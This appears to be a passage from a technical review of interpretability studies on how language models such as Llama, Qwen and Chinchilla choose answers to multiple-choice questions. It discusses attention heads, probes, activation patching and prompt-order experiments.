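Picking the best of many heads can also produce a high accuracy by luck. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and on 500 questions chance typically shifts a head's measured accuracy by about 2 points, so the top head will tend to look better than it is. The reported accuracies avoid this problem because they come from the other 9,500 questions. The comparison with the model's own output is still uneven, because only the choice of head used the correct answers to the first 500 questions.

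The study includes a version that needs no answers from the question set. This version ranks the heads on a synthetic task, finding a given word among the options, and averages the scores of the top 5 per cent. The study also compares the QK-score with PriDe, a correction that estimates the model's preference for each letter on a sample of questions and removes it from the output. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. Only the results in the second column of figures use solved examples.

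| Question set | Model's answer | Model's answer, one solved example | Model's answer with PriDe | Best head | Heads from the synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| CosmosQA | 80.6 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| HellaSwag | 38.8 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 63.4 | 49.1 |
| HaluDialogue | 51.2 | 50.9 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

The heads from the synthetic task improved on the model's own answers by about 10 points on HellaSwag, less than half the gain from the best head, and by almost nothing on HaluDialogue. Averaging about fifty heads instead of using one may explain some of this shortfall, but the results suggest that the larger gains depend on using similar questions to choose the head.

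The model's weak baseline explains much of the remaining gap between its own accuracy and that of the best head. On HellaSwag, a single solved example raised the model's accuracy by 22 points, and PriDe raised it by 24 without any example. A plain instruction to select the correct answer also helped. Over three wordings, the model averaged 51.7 per cent on a subset of 1,000 questions, against 67.9 per cent for the best head. The model evidently had information about the right continuation that the letters it chose did not reflect, but a preference for certain letters and an unfamiliar format account for most of the gap.

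PriDe works less well in the older Llama 2 7B, where it reduced accuracy on HaluDialogue from 21.1 to 3.0 per cent, while the best head reached 37.1 per cent. A good head can therefore be the more reliable way to read out a weak model's choice. But in a separate comparison on HellaSwag, the best head reached only 38 per cent, while scoring each answer text as a continuation, with no letters involved, reached 52 per cent.

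The head and the model each answer some questions correctly that the other gets wrong. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the best head was right and the model wrong on 8.0 per cent of MMLU questions, while the reverse happened on 6.1 per cent. On HaluDialogue the figures were 15.1 and 6.4 per cent. The head and the output seem to reflect overlapping information, each imperfectly. The head is clearly more accurate on some question sets and barely more accurate on others.

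A high QK-score does not show that the model uses the head. To test whether it does, the study set the outputs of all heads with above-chance scores to zero, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to chance. As a control, the study removed the same number of randomly chosen heads in five separate draws, and concluded from the comparison that the select-and-copy heads have a causal role.

In two models with further training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the select-and-copy heads still did substantial damage, but in some cases removing random heads did about as much. The study suggests that other heads may contribute to the choice in such models. Removing a large group of heads may also disrupt the network in general, since later layers do not normally receive outputs of exactly zero. Because the test removes the heads as a group, it cannot show which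 of them matter or what each one writes.

### Lookup or carry-forward in Llama

A head's OV circuit could copy the letter, as on the carry-forward route, or information identifying the option, which later heads use to look up the label, as in Chinchilla. The head's QK-score does not show which of these it copies, and select-and-copy heads cannot be distinguished from content gatherers by where they attend.

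One of them, L17 H24, ranks among the top 1 per cent of heads by QK-score in Llama 3.1 8B on all four question sets, with and without solved examples. In Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, it is the strongest of the heads that Sun and colleagues found by patching. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found the same head by a third method in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, which compares transformers with state-space models. State-space models compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size and do worse on MMLU.

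Bick and colleagues removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time, starting from the last. MMLU accuracy held steady until they removed layer 17, then dropped sharply. They therefore kept the model through layer 17 and removed every attention head in layers 16 and 17 except L16 H22 and L17 H24. L16 H22 attends from the newline at the end of each option to the earlier tokens of that option. L17 H24 attends from the end of the prompt to these newlines.

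The cut-down model still answered 66.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. It scored 24.4 per cent without L16 H22 and 25.6 per cent without L17 H24, about what guessing would give. In all three cases, it averaged about 39 per cent on tasks that don't require a letter. Bick and colleagues also restricted L16 H22 to tokens within each option and L17 H24 to the newlines, and report that the model was as accurate as the unmodified one.

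This is the best evidence for the carry-forward route. The cut-down model has no attention heads after layer 17, so nothing can use the output of L17 H24 to look up a label. The letter has to come from what L17 H24 reads at the newlines, with at most some further processing by the MLP in the same layer.

The experiments of Sun and colleagues fit this account. They found that the tokens of the four options already form separate clusters, one per option, along the directions that the OV circuit of L17 H24 reads. When they passed the average representation of an option through this circuit, the result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the direction that the head writes when the model chooses that option.

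The head thus copies an existing code for an option, and its attention determines which option's code it copies. Sun and colleagues confirmed this on questions where a persuasive passage had changed the model's answer. Replacing the head's whole output with its output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the correct option by 47.3 points on average, and replacing only its attention pattern raised it by 42.1 points. They could also steer the model towards any option by changing the head's key at the end of that option along a single direction.

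Bick and colleagues describe their results as an extension of the Chinchilla study, but the heads they link across the two studies do not have the same roles. They link L16 H22, their "gather head", to Chinchilla's content gatherers, and L17 H24, their "aggregate head", to its correct-letter heads. However, L17 H24 attends from the final position to the end of an answer, as Chinchilla's content gatherers do, and it does not need to attend to the labels, as the correct-letter heads do. Lieberum and colleagues did not identify a counterpart to L16 H22 because they left open how information collects at the end of an answer.

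L17 H24 therefore has the attention pattern of a content gatherer and, in the cut-down model, supplies the letter without a lookup. It may work differently in the complete model, which has 14 more layers whose heads may also attend to the labels.

Other components can also do part of a removed head's work, at least when the model has to recall values from a list of word–number pairs. With 20 pairs, the complete model was right 85.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent without L16 H22 and 62 per cent without L17 H24, much smaller losses than the cut-down model's on MMLU.

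One result hints that Llama uses lookup in some prompts. *Listening to the Wise Few* also calculated QK-scores with the keys at the labels instead of the newlines. Without solved examples, these scores were almost useless in Llama 3.1 8B, but after five examples some heads did well. The study calls the poor result consistent with the Chinchilla findings, but a correct-letter head should do well on this test because its query picks out the right label, and Chinchilla has such heads even without examples. Llama may develop a similar pattern only after the prompt has shown how questions and letters go together.

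With the usual labels, L17 H24 might instead copy only the option's place in the list, and the MLP after it might turn "third" into "C" through a learned association. The model would then neither carry the letter forward nor look it up.

Path patching from L17 H24 to the queries of later heads would show whether it changes which label any of them attend to, as happens with the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla. Changing the labels would test the carry-forward route more directly. One version of the Mercury question could have the labels A, B, C and D, and another M, N, O and P, with the planets in the same order. The experimenter would run the first version but replace the residual stream at the newline after "Mercury", just before layer 17, with the one from the second. If the model answers "O", the letter travelled through the newline. If it still answers "C", the letter came from either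 the printed label or the option's place in the list, and blocking the final position's attention to the labels would show which.

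## Whether the model settles on an answer before it settles on a letter

The heads that attend from the final position to the end of the correct option must somehow distinguish it from the other options. One possibility is that the model evaluates each option while processing it and stores the result at the end of the option. A head could then use much the same query for every question, one that matches a favourable result. Another possibility is that this position holds only the meaning of the answer text, so the query has to change with the question. In the planet example, the query would have to match "Mercury" better than "Venus".

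A *correct-answer feature* is a direction in the residual stream at the end of an option that works as a score for how good the option is. Wong and colleagues looked for these features in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They concluded that these models first select an option and later find its letter.

### Signals of correctness inside the options

They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the residual stream at the labels of the colour questions. The vectors clustered by label, and within clusters they separated by whether the preceding option was correct. At label C, for instance, the vector depended on whether B was the right answer. This separation was clearest in the middle layers. Label A lay apart from the rest, perhaps because no option precedes it.

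The labels thus seem to contain some information about an earlier correct option, although in the colour questions this may reflect only a repeated word. The ARC-Easy plots are much less clear, but a few layers, such as layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, may show some separation.

Chinchilla's correct-letter heads do not appear to rely on such a trace. Lieberum and colleagues averaged the heads' attention scores over 1,024 prompts and isolated the part that varies only with the keys at the labels. This part did not point to the right letter in any of the heads, which needed a query specific to the prompt.

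The option boundaries are a better place to look for the model's decision. Wong and colleagues used linear probes there to predict whether the model would choose each option. The model rejects three options in four, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time. They therefore used two measures other than accuracy. The first, AUC, is the probability that a randomly picked chosen option scores higher than a randomly picked rejected one. The second is how often the option the model chose has the highest score of the four.

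Both measures were low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high to the end. Wong and colleagues then applied the ARC-Easy probe to the colour questions without retraining it. Both measures reached their maximum of 1.0 across layers 12 to 27 in Llama and 20 to 35 in Qwen.

The transfer suggests that the probe detects something more general than scientific knowledge. The perfect score on the colour questions is less impressive than it sounds, though, because any signal of how well an option fits the question would achieve it.

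The probe's score for option A comes from a vector that the model computes without access to B, C or D. If the chosen option usually gets the highest score on ARC-Easy, then the choice can usually be predicted from judgements made largely without comparing options. That is plausible for a question like the one about Mercury, which a person could answer from the phrase "closest to the Sun" without seeing the options.

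*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) suggests that models may regard several options as correct, so the model may not label one option right and three wrong. It could still compute a score at each boundary, but some later step must then compare the scores.

### The winner's place and the winner's letter

To find where the model might combine these judgements, Wong and colleagues trained their four-way probes, which predict the winning option, on the newlines after the last option and on the tokens of the answer prefix (the word "Answer" with its colon and opening bracket). The probes became accurate in the middle layers at the newlines, but at the answer prefix they stayed weak until the later layers, where they improved sharply.

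The probe's accuracy at the newlines fell again in later layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that the information is no longer needed there once attention heads have copied it into the answer prefix. But copying doesn't erase the original, so later layers must have overwritten it or put it into a form the probe could not read.

In ordinary prompts, the first option is always A and the third always C. A probe trained on them could therefore have learned to detect either the winner's place in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by reassigning the labels at random and leaving the answer texts in order. For example:

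```
(B) Venus
(D) Earth
(A) Mercury
(C) Mars
```

Mercury is still third, but its letter is now A. A probe that had learned the option's position would still predict C, while one that had learned its letter would predict A. Wong and colleagues scored the probes against both position and letter, without retraining them.

After the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list from the middle layers, but they could not identify its letter from any layer. Near the final position, they could identify the new letter from the late layers with almost perfect accuracy, but no longer the option's place.

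This is the clearest evidence that the two pieces of information are separate. Wong and colleagues describe the first as a choice in "content space", but their four-way probe must be detecting the chosen option's position rather than its content in the ordinary sense. The text of the chosen option differs from question to question, and third options, for example, share only their position in the list.

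"Early" here refers to earlier layers, because a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt together, one layer at a time. A token further to the left does not finish its computation first. At layer 20, attention at the final bracket can use the information the newlines hold after layer 19, but nothing that later layers add to them. The order that Wong and colleagues propose is possible because probes can read the winner's place at the newlines in the middle layers, before they can read the letter at the end of the prompt. However, the probes alone cannot show that the letter depends on the place.

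### Changing the verdict on an option

Wong and colleagues tested this with activation patching, using two kinds of altered prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is the original Mercury question, with C as the right letter. One altered prompt swaps the labels of the right option and another option, so Mercury is still third but is labeled A. The other swaps the texts of the options, so Mercury moves to first place and the labels stay in alphabetical order. In both versions, Mercury is still the right answer, but its letter is now A.

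They ran the altered prompt with some activations from the clean run and measured how far the logit of the clean letter recovered:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit of C in each run, and "corrupt" refers to the altered prompt. If C has a logit of 18 in the clean run, 10 in the altered run and 16 after patching, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. Zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it restored the logit completely. Values can also fall below zero or above one.

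The first patch changed only the score that the correctness probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $r$ the residual stream at an option boundary, the patched vector is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupt}} + \big(w \cdot r_{\text{clean}} - w \cdot r_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\, w$$

The patch leaves everything orthogonal to $w$ as it was in the altered prompt. Because the labels and texts no longer match up as before, Wong and colleagues had to decide which boundary should receive which clean value. They tried matching the options by label, so that the value from C went to C, and by text, so that the value from Mercury went to Mercury. They patched both options involved in the swap and, for comparison, repeated the experiment patching the whole vector.

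| Model | Swapped | Correctness direction, matched by label | Correctness direction, matched by text | Whole vector, matched by label | Whole vector, matched by text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Labels | 0.870 | −0.01 | 0.937 | 1.02 |
| Llama | Texts | 0.747 | −0.281 | 0.178 | 0.702 |
| Qwen | Labels | 0.450 | 0.047 | 0.717 | 0.760 |
| Qwen | Texts | 0.380 | −0.003 | 0.910 | 0.713 |

Changing a single direction had a large effect in Llama and a moderate one in Qwen, but only when the options were matched by label. Wong and colleagues infer that the option boundary has a component tied to the label, perhaps a feature that later attention uses to connect the winning option to its letter.

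The pattern would be much the same if the model scored each option for correctness without linking the score to any letter. Matching the options by text replaces Mercury's score in one prompt with its score in the other. Mercury is correct in both prompts, so the two scores should be similar and the patch should change very little. Matching by label gives Mercury's high score to Venus, which now has the label C, and Venus's low score to Mercury. If the model picks the option with the higher score, it will pick Venus and answer C. The −0.281 in Llama doesn't fit this account perfectly, and suggests that Mercury's score also depends somewhat on its position.

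The results are therefore good evidence that a verdict at the option boundary influences the answer, but weak evidence that the verdict is tied to a label. In Qwen, less than half the effect passes through this direction, and the rest may depend on other directions.

The whole-vector results also help to show how the letter reaches the final position. After a label swap, "Mercury" stays in the same place but has a different label. Matching by text replaces the vector after "(A) Mercury" with the one from "(C) Mercury", and likewise for Venus. If the model stored only that the answer was the third option and then read the label printed there, it would still answer A after the patch. Instead, the patch restored the logit of C fully in Llama and to about three quarters in Qwen. In both models, the option boundary evidently carries information about the letter forward, as it appears to do in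 the cut-down version of Llama 3.1 8B.

When the texts were swapped and the options matched by label, replacing the whole vector in Llama had much less effect (0.178) than changing only the correctness direction (0.747). This remains puzzling because the whole vector includes that direction. Wong and colleagues think the complete vector conflicts with the surrounding text. In Qwen, the same replacement worked very well.

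### Changing the record of the winner

A second experiment tested the four-way probe. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per answer, and together the rows span a small subspace of the residual stream. Wong and colleagues replaced only the part of the vector inside that subspace:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupt}} + P\,(r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{corrupt}})$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. Patching the newlines after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, nor did patching the word "Answer". Faithfulness increased sharply only at the opening bracket, the last token before the letter. There it even exceeded one, which means that the patched run favoured the clean letter more strongly than the clean run did.

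The probes' success at the bracket is unsurprising, since they read the letter there just before the model produces it. Their failure at the newlines matters more, because that is where the model was supposed to have recorded its choice.

Half of that failure was predictable. When only the labels change, Mercury is third in both prompts, so the patch replaces the record "third" with an identical one and cannot change the answer. The prompts with swapped texts are a proper test, because the record should change from "first" to "third", but the patch had almost no effect there either.

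One explanation is that the record is a by-product that the probe can read but nothing later in the network uses. Another is that the final position gets the same information from elsewhere. The separate verdicts are still present at the option boundaries, where select-and-copy heads attend, and patching a summary of them does not change them. The subspace may also miss part of what the model uses.

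None of these explanations supports the claim that the models "first commit to a winning option" before the prompt asks for an answer. Wong and colleagues write that the signals after the last option do not control the letter on their own. Their interventions support the claim that the models evaluate individual options early, but the only evidence that the models also choose among them early is that a probe can decode the choice. The comparison could happen at the final position, when a head attends more to one option boundary than to the others.

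### Questions that come after the options

*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues against even early evaluation as the main mechanism. Its first example is a question asking which of the listed hands would win at rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", the model can't yet tell whether it is right, because rock wins if the second option is "scissors" and loses if it is "paper". The same difficulty arises whenever a decisive detail comes after the options.

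Models can answer at least some questions of this sort, so they must have another method, such as comparing the options at the end. But they may use it only for these questions and still judge each option separately on ordinary ones, where that is possible.

The post tests this by moving the question. In one format the question precedes the options, as usual. In the other, the options come first:

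```
A) Venus
B) Earth
C) Mercury
D) Mars
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Answer: (
```

At the end of "Mercury", the model has no information about the question, so the option boundary cannot contain a verdict. If the model relied mainly on verdicts in the usual format, we would expect it to depend on different heads in this format.

The author tested several Llama models on ARC-Easy, simple addition, vocabulary definitions and a task that asks which option is a given word. For the main experiment, the author used three combinations of model and task with at least 90 per cent accuracy in both formats: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on vocabulary, and Llama 3.2 3B on the word-matching task. For each combination and format, the author listed the heads that together account for 80 per cent of the direct effect on the correct answer, much as Lieberum and colleagues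 did.

The two lists were nearly identical in all three cases. The top heads were the same and in the same order, and very few heads appeared in only one list. The result holds across two model sizes, models with and without instruction tuning, and tasks that require knowledge as well as one that requires only matching.

The lists include *correct-label heads*, which give significant attention to the label of the right option, and *correct-newline heads*, which give significant attention to the newline at the end of that option. The first group resembles Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The second attends to the same place as the decision heads of Sun and colleagues, but the heads in the post were chosen for their direct effect on the letter. This direct effect needs no later lookup, so both routes to the letter may operate in the same model.

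Finding the same heads in both formats is weaker evidence against early verdicts than it first appears. Direct effects pick out the components that write the letter, which come last. Earlier components could evaluate the options in one format and compare them in another, then pass the result to the same heads. The author acknowledges that a circuit based on verdicts might work through indirect effects or share its heads with the other circuit. The author also stresses that the experiments cover only Llama 3 models and that a list of heads doesn't fully describe a mechanism.

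A single head could even use both kinds of information. The score that decides where it attends is a dot product, so it can be split into parts:

$$q \cdot k = q \cdot k_{\text{text}} + q \cdot k_{\text{verdict}}$$

When the options come first, only the match between the question and the answer text can contribute to an option's score. When the question comes first, a verdict can also add to the score. If the verdict increased the right option's lead from 2 to 4, its share of the attention would rise from about 71 to about 95 per cent. The same head would appear in both lists, though its choice would be much clearer when the question comes first. This division is a conjecture, but it fits both the patching results and the lists.

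Requiring 90 per cent accuracy in both formats makes the comparison cleaner, but it also favours questions the model can answer without early verdicts. The post describes the loss from putting the options first as small, and in one case accuracy rose, from 41.8 to 74.8 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In three other cases it fell by 30 points or more, including a drop from 91.6 to 55.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the four tasks. If early verdicts help the model, their absence should show in these three cases, but the post does not compare the heads there.

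### When the evidence comes too late for the options

A larger study of prompt order suggests that the processing a model does as it reads the options matters a good deal on harder questions. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension prompts, each with a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3 per cent when the passage came first and 54.5 per cent when it came after the options, which is about what they scored with no passage.

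When asked to repeat the options, the models did so correctly about 94 per cent of the time in both orders, so they had not forgotten them. Five solved examples recovered only 3.1 points, so an unfamiliar format does not explain most of the loss. The effect also extends beyond small models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial Google model, scored 87.4 per cent with the passage first and 75.5 per cent with it last.

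Ok and Lee argue that accuracy is lower when the passage follows the options because causal masking prevents the option tokens from attending to it. To test this, they copied the residual stream at the option tokens, in the middle and later layers, from the run with the passage first into the run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, closing about 40 per cent of the gap between the two orders. Repeating the options after the passage, which requires no intervention in the network, raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

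They also kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to it. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5 per cent. This probably exaggerates how much the options depend on the passage, because the blocked models scored about 12 points lower than models given no passage, so part of the drop must come from the intervention itself. The copying experiment is more reliable, and it shows that information gathered at the options helps the model to answer. But that information may be a richer interpretation of each answer text in light of the passage, rather than a decision about which answer is correct.

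Ok and Lee's results are compatible with those of the LessWrong post. The final position can attend to both the options and the text after them, so it can match a short question to one of four answers. Matching a whole passage to the options in the few remaining layers is harder, and the models do it badly unless the option tokens already contain information from the passage.

Wong and colleagues and the LessWrong post therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which appears in both studies, can evaluate options as it reads them, and changing the evaluation changes its answer. It can also answer at least one set of questions almost perfectly when no such evaluation is possible, using nearly the same heads to write the letter. Early evaluation is best understood as an aid to a choice that the model can also make later. How much the model relies on it in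 ordinary prompts is still unknown, because neither study removed the evaluations from all four options and measured how many questions the model then got wrong.

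## How a correct-letter head finds the matching label

A correct-letter head has to find the chosen option's label, whether Chinchilla evaluates each option as it processes it or compares them all at the end. Each label comes before its answer text, so causal masking prevents the label's key from including information about that text. Most of the information about which label to attend to should therefore come from the query. Lieberum and colleagues tried to work out what these heads' queries and keys encode, and to describe it simply enough to write as a short program.

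### Four parts of an attention score

For each correct-letter head, they collected the query at the final position and the keys at the four labels in 1,024 questions. They then split every query and key into the average over all the questions, marked $\mu$, and whatever was left, marked $\delta$:

$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta \qquad k = k_\mu + k_\delta$$

The average key covers all four labels. What remains at C is therefore anything that sets C apart from a typical label, plus anything specific to the question. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

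$$q \cdot k = \underbrace{q_\mu \cdot k_\mu + q_\delta \cdot k_\mu}_{\text{same for all four labels}} + \underbrace{q_\mu \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta}_{\text{can differ between labels}}$$

The first term is the same number for every label in every question. The second changes from question to question, but within a question it adds the same amount to A, B, C and D, so it cannot favour one. The term $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$ differs between labels, but its query never changes, so it can favour the right label only if the keys depend on which answer is right. In $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$, both the query and the key can vary.

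Therefore, only the last two terms could determine which label the head attends to. The earlier test of the keys rules out $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$, and Lieberum and colleagues found that in every correct-letter head, only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ identified the right label. The term with the average query may still contain a fixed bias toward some letter, but that bias is the same whichever answer is right.

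The average query, $q_\mu$, may also keep these heads from attending to the prompt's other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that it encodes roughly "is this any label?", which would give all four labels a high score and leave the choice among them to $q_\delta$. They infer this from the heads' almost exclusive attention to labels and did not test it separately.

### From 128 dimensions to three

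A query or key in these heads is a list of 128 numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with choosing a label. To find the part that matters, Lieberum and colleagues pooled the centred queries and keys of each head and applied singular value decomposition (SVD). If $X$ is a matrix with one of these vectors in each row, SVD writes it as

$$X = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$, $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, are perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the vectors vary along them. Pooling the queries with the keys expresses both in the same directions, so they can still be compared.

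The first three directions held roughly 65 to 80 per cent of the variance, depending on the head. In every head, further directions added much less, so Lieberum and colleagues kept three. The reduced query is

$$\tilde q = q_\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{3} (q_\delta \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

and the reduced key has the same form. The term that selects the label then becomes a sum of only three products:

$$\tilde q_\delta \cdot \tilde k_\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (q_\delta \cdot v_i)(k_\delta \cdot v_i)$$

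Preserving a large share of the variance doesn't guarantee that a head still works, so Lieberum and colleagues tested the reduced version in two ways. They first recalculated the heads' direct effects with the reduced queries, keys and values, and found that the effects did not change substantially.

The second test measured the total effect. The researchers took the queries and keys from one question, reduced them to three dimensions and calculated the resulting attention pattern. They then ran the model on another question and imposed this pattern on the heads at the final position. If the pattern determines which letter the model picks, the model should now favour the letter that was correct in the first question. The reduced queries and keys shifted the model's answer as effectively as the full ones.

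Neither version restored as much performance as patching all 45 output components, because this test changed only the correct-letter heads. Using three dimensions instead of 128 lost no performance. The discarded dimensions contain a fifth to a third of the variance, but the heads apparently don't need it to choose among A, B, C and D on ordinary exam questions. Lieberum and colleagues made the replacement only at the labels and the final position, because they had derived the subspace from those tokens alone and it might not be valid elsewhere.

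### The tetrahedron in L40 H62

Plotted in three coordinates, the keys for each label form a tight cluster in L40 H62, the correct-letter head with the largest direct effect. The four clusters lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. Queries from questions whose answer is C point in the same direction as the keys at C, and the same holds for the other letters.

The queries are much less cleanly separated than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys are the same whichever answer is right, while the spread in the queries reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer.

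The following numbers are made up for illustration. The four keys are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the query points exactly at the key for C, (−1, 1, −1). The scores leave out the constant scaling factor.

| Label | Key | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 2% |
| B | (1, −1, −1) | −1 | 2% |
| C | (−1, 1, −1) | 3 | 95% |
| D | (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | 2% |

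The score for C is (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3. Each of the other keys matches the query in one coordinate and differs in two, which gives a score of −1. C's score is 4 higher than each of the others, so C gets about 95 per cent of the attention.

A model that favours B and C equally might produce a query halfway between them, (0, 0, −1). B and C would then each score 1, and A and D would each score −1. The head would give B and C 44 per cent of its attention each, and A and D 6 per cent each. It would copy mostly a mixture of B and C, and other components would have to determine which letter the model outputs.

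The same example shows why the average query could be important. Suppose the prompt also contains 100 other tokens, each with a score of 0. With the scores in the table, C would receive only about 17 per cent of the attention, because there are so many other tokens. If the average query and key added 6 to the score of every label, C would have a score of 9 and the other labels 5. C would then receive about 94 per cent of the attention, and the 100 other tokens combined would receive just over 1 per cent.

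Four labels need three dimensions to be equally distinct. If their keys lay on a line, a query could give the highest score only to the labels at the two ends. In two dimensions, a query could select any of the four, for example with the keys at the corners of a square. But the two neighbours of the right label would then score higher than the label opposite, so some mistakes would be easier to make than others. In three dimensions, the keys can form a regular tetrahedron, where every wrong label is equally far from the right one.

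The real heads don't separate the letters this cleanly. Lieberum and colleagues compared the average query and key directions for each letter and found that in every correct-letter head at least two letters overlap significantly. In the illustration, moving D's key to (−1, 0, 0), closer to C's, would reduce C's share of the attention from 95 to 85 per cent and raise D's to about 12. If different pairs of letters overlap in different heads, the heads together could still separate all four, but this is a conjecture.

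### The head as a short program

From this analysis, Lieberum and colleagues wrote pseudocode, an informal program, for what a correct-letter head does at the final position. In words, it has five steps:

1. Read from the keys which item of the list each token labels.
2. Read from the query the number of the correct item.
3. Find the token whose item number best matches the number in the query.
4. Read from the values which letter is printed there.
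5. Raise the logit of that letter.

In the planet example, the query would specify item three, the key at the third label would match it, and the head would copy "C". The program takes as given the number of the correct item, which content gatherers such as L24 H18 appear to supply. It doesn't cover how they choose the option.

Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that these steps essentially restate how any attention head works, with names for the queries, keys and values. The names are therefore the one part of the program that is specific to Chinchilla, and the researchers describe them as correct only to a first approximation.

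The name "item number" suggests a quantity that stays the same whether the labels are A, B, C and D or V, X, Y and Z. But changing the labels made the keys and queries shorter, though their direction stayed roughly the same. The program also doesn't predict what would happen with a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. Nanda writes that the heads kind of track an item's place in the list, but that the feature is "pretty messy".

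The program also simplifies the third step by choosing a single token. The real head spreads its attention according to the scores, so its output can be a blend of letters, as with the query halfway between B and C. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that code-like descriptions may suit a coarse account of how a whole circuit works, but that a closer analysis probably has to use the vectors and matrices themselves. This seems right for a head whose behaviour depends on a vector's length as well as its direction.

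### Why token position is an unlikely explanation

D always comes after A in the prompt, so the subspace might just encode each token's position. The query would then specify a position, such as token 110, and each key would contain its own token's position. Lieberum and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation but claim to have only partly ruled it out.

Their first argument is that the two questions in each patching test usually differ in length, so the labels are at different token positions and a patch that relied on position should have worked badly. This argument is weaker than it looks because, by their description, the query and the keys both came from the same question. If the query and the key at C both encoded position 110, they would still match after the transfer.

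The second argument is better. The keys form a tight cluster for each label, even though a label's position varies across the 1,024 questions. C might be token 45 after a short question and token 110 after a long one. If the keys encoded position, they would spread out, and C in a long question could have the same key as D in a shorter one. Chinchilla's position encoding also represents the distance between tokens instead of their absolute position, so the model would have to compute absolute position before the keys could encode it.

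### A head that relies on the keys alone

The program encodes the identity of the right option in the query. Lieberum and colleagues suggest an alternative algorithm for L30 H45 that encodes it in the keys instead. In that algorithm, the head does not attend to any label after the right answer and, among the remaining labels, attends most to the one with the most wrong answers before it.

Until the right answer appears, the number of wrong answers before a label is its place in the list minus one. The keys could therefore combine a fixed preference for later labels with one piece of information about the question that rules out every label after the right answer. The same query would work for all questions.

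The table gives the share of attention on each label in an illustration where each earlier wrong answer adds 1 to a label's score.

| Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0% |
| D | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% |

The right label always receives the most attention. A steeper preference for later labels would concentrate attention on it further. If each wrong answer added 3 to the score, C would receive 95 per cent of the attention when it is correct. Attention would still be most concentrated when the answer is A, because every other label would be ruled out. If the model did not recognise any option as right, the head would attend mostly to D, since nothing would rule out the last label. Both tendencies would help to identify such a head.

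In the four-term split, this algorithm would appear in $q_\mu \cdot k_\delta$, the product of a constant query and varying keys. In the correct-letter heads, that term carries no information about the right answer, so they do not work this way. L30 H45 is not a correct-letter head, so it might still use this algorithm. One could test this by replacing its query with its average query over many questions. If the head relied on the keys alone, it would still attend to the right label, whereas a correct-letter head would no longer do so reliably.

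The algorithm also cannot work when the question follows the options, because no label can then record that the answer has appeared. The LessWrong post on correct-answer features lists Llama heads that attend to the correct label in that format, so those heads must find it some other way.

Selection by the keys is much easier at the end of an option, where the model has already processed the answer text. The decision heads of Sun and colleagues attend there, and seem to select in just this way. Sun and colleagues approximated the score that such a head gives to the end of option $j$ by a product of three numbers:

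$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_N)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_N$ is the residual stream at the final position, and $r_j$ is the residual stream at the end of the option. The directions $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fitted to reproduce the head's scores, and $c$ is a constant.

The first two factors are the same for every option. Their product was positive on all the prompts that Sun and colleagues evaluated, so in this approximation the query affects only how sharply the head concentrates its attention. The ranking of the options depends entirely on $u_k \cdot r_j$. One dimension is enough because the same end of the line always scores higher with the query, and earlier layers move the chosen option towards that end. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads cannot work this way because their keys stay fixed and the query has to change.

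### What the three dimensions leave open

Lieberum and colleagues used SVD to find the subspace. The closest alternative they discuss is distributed alignment search, in which the experimenter proposes a feature, such as the number of the correct item, and then trains a direction to behave as that feature should. SVD does not use the proposed feature, so it is less likely to produce a direction that fits the hypothesis by accident. They point out that it is also more likely to miss a subspace that is important to the model.

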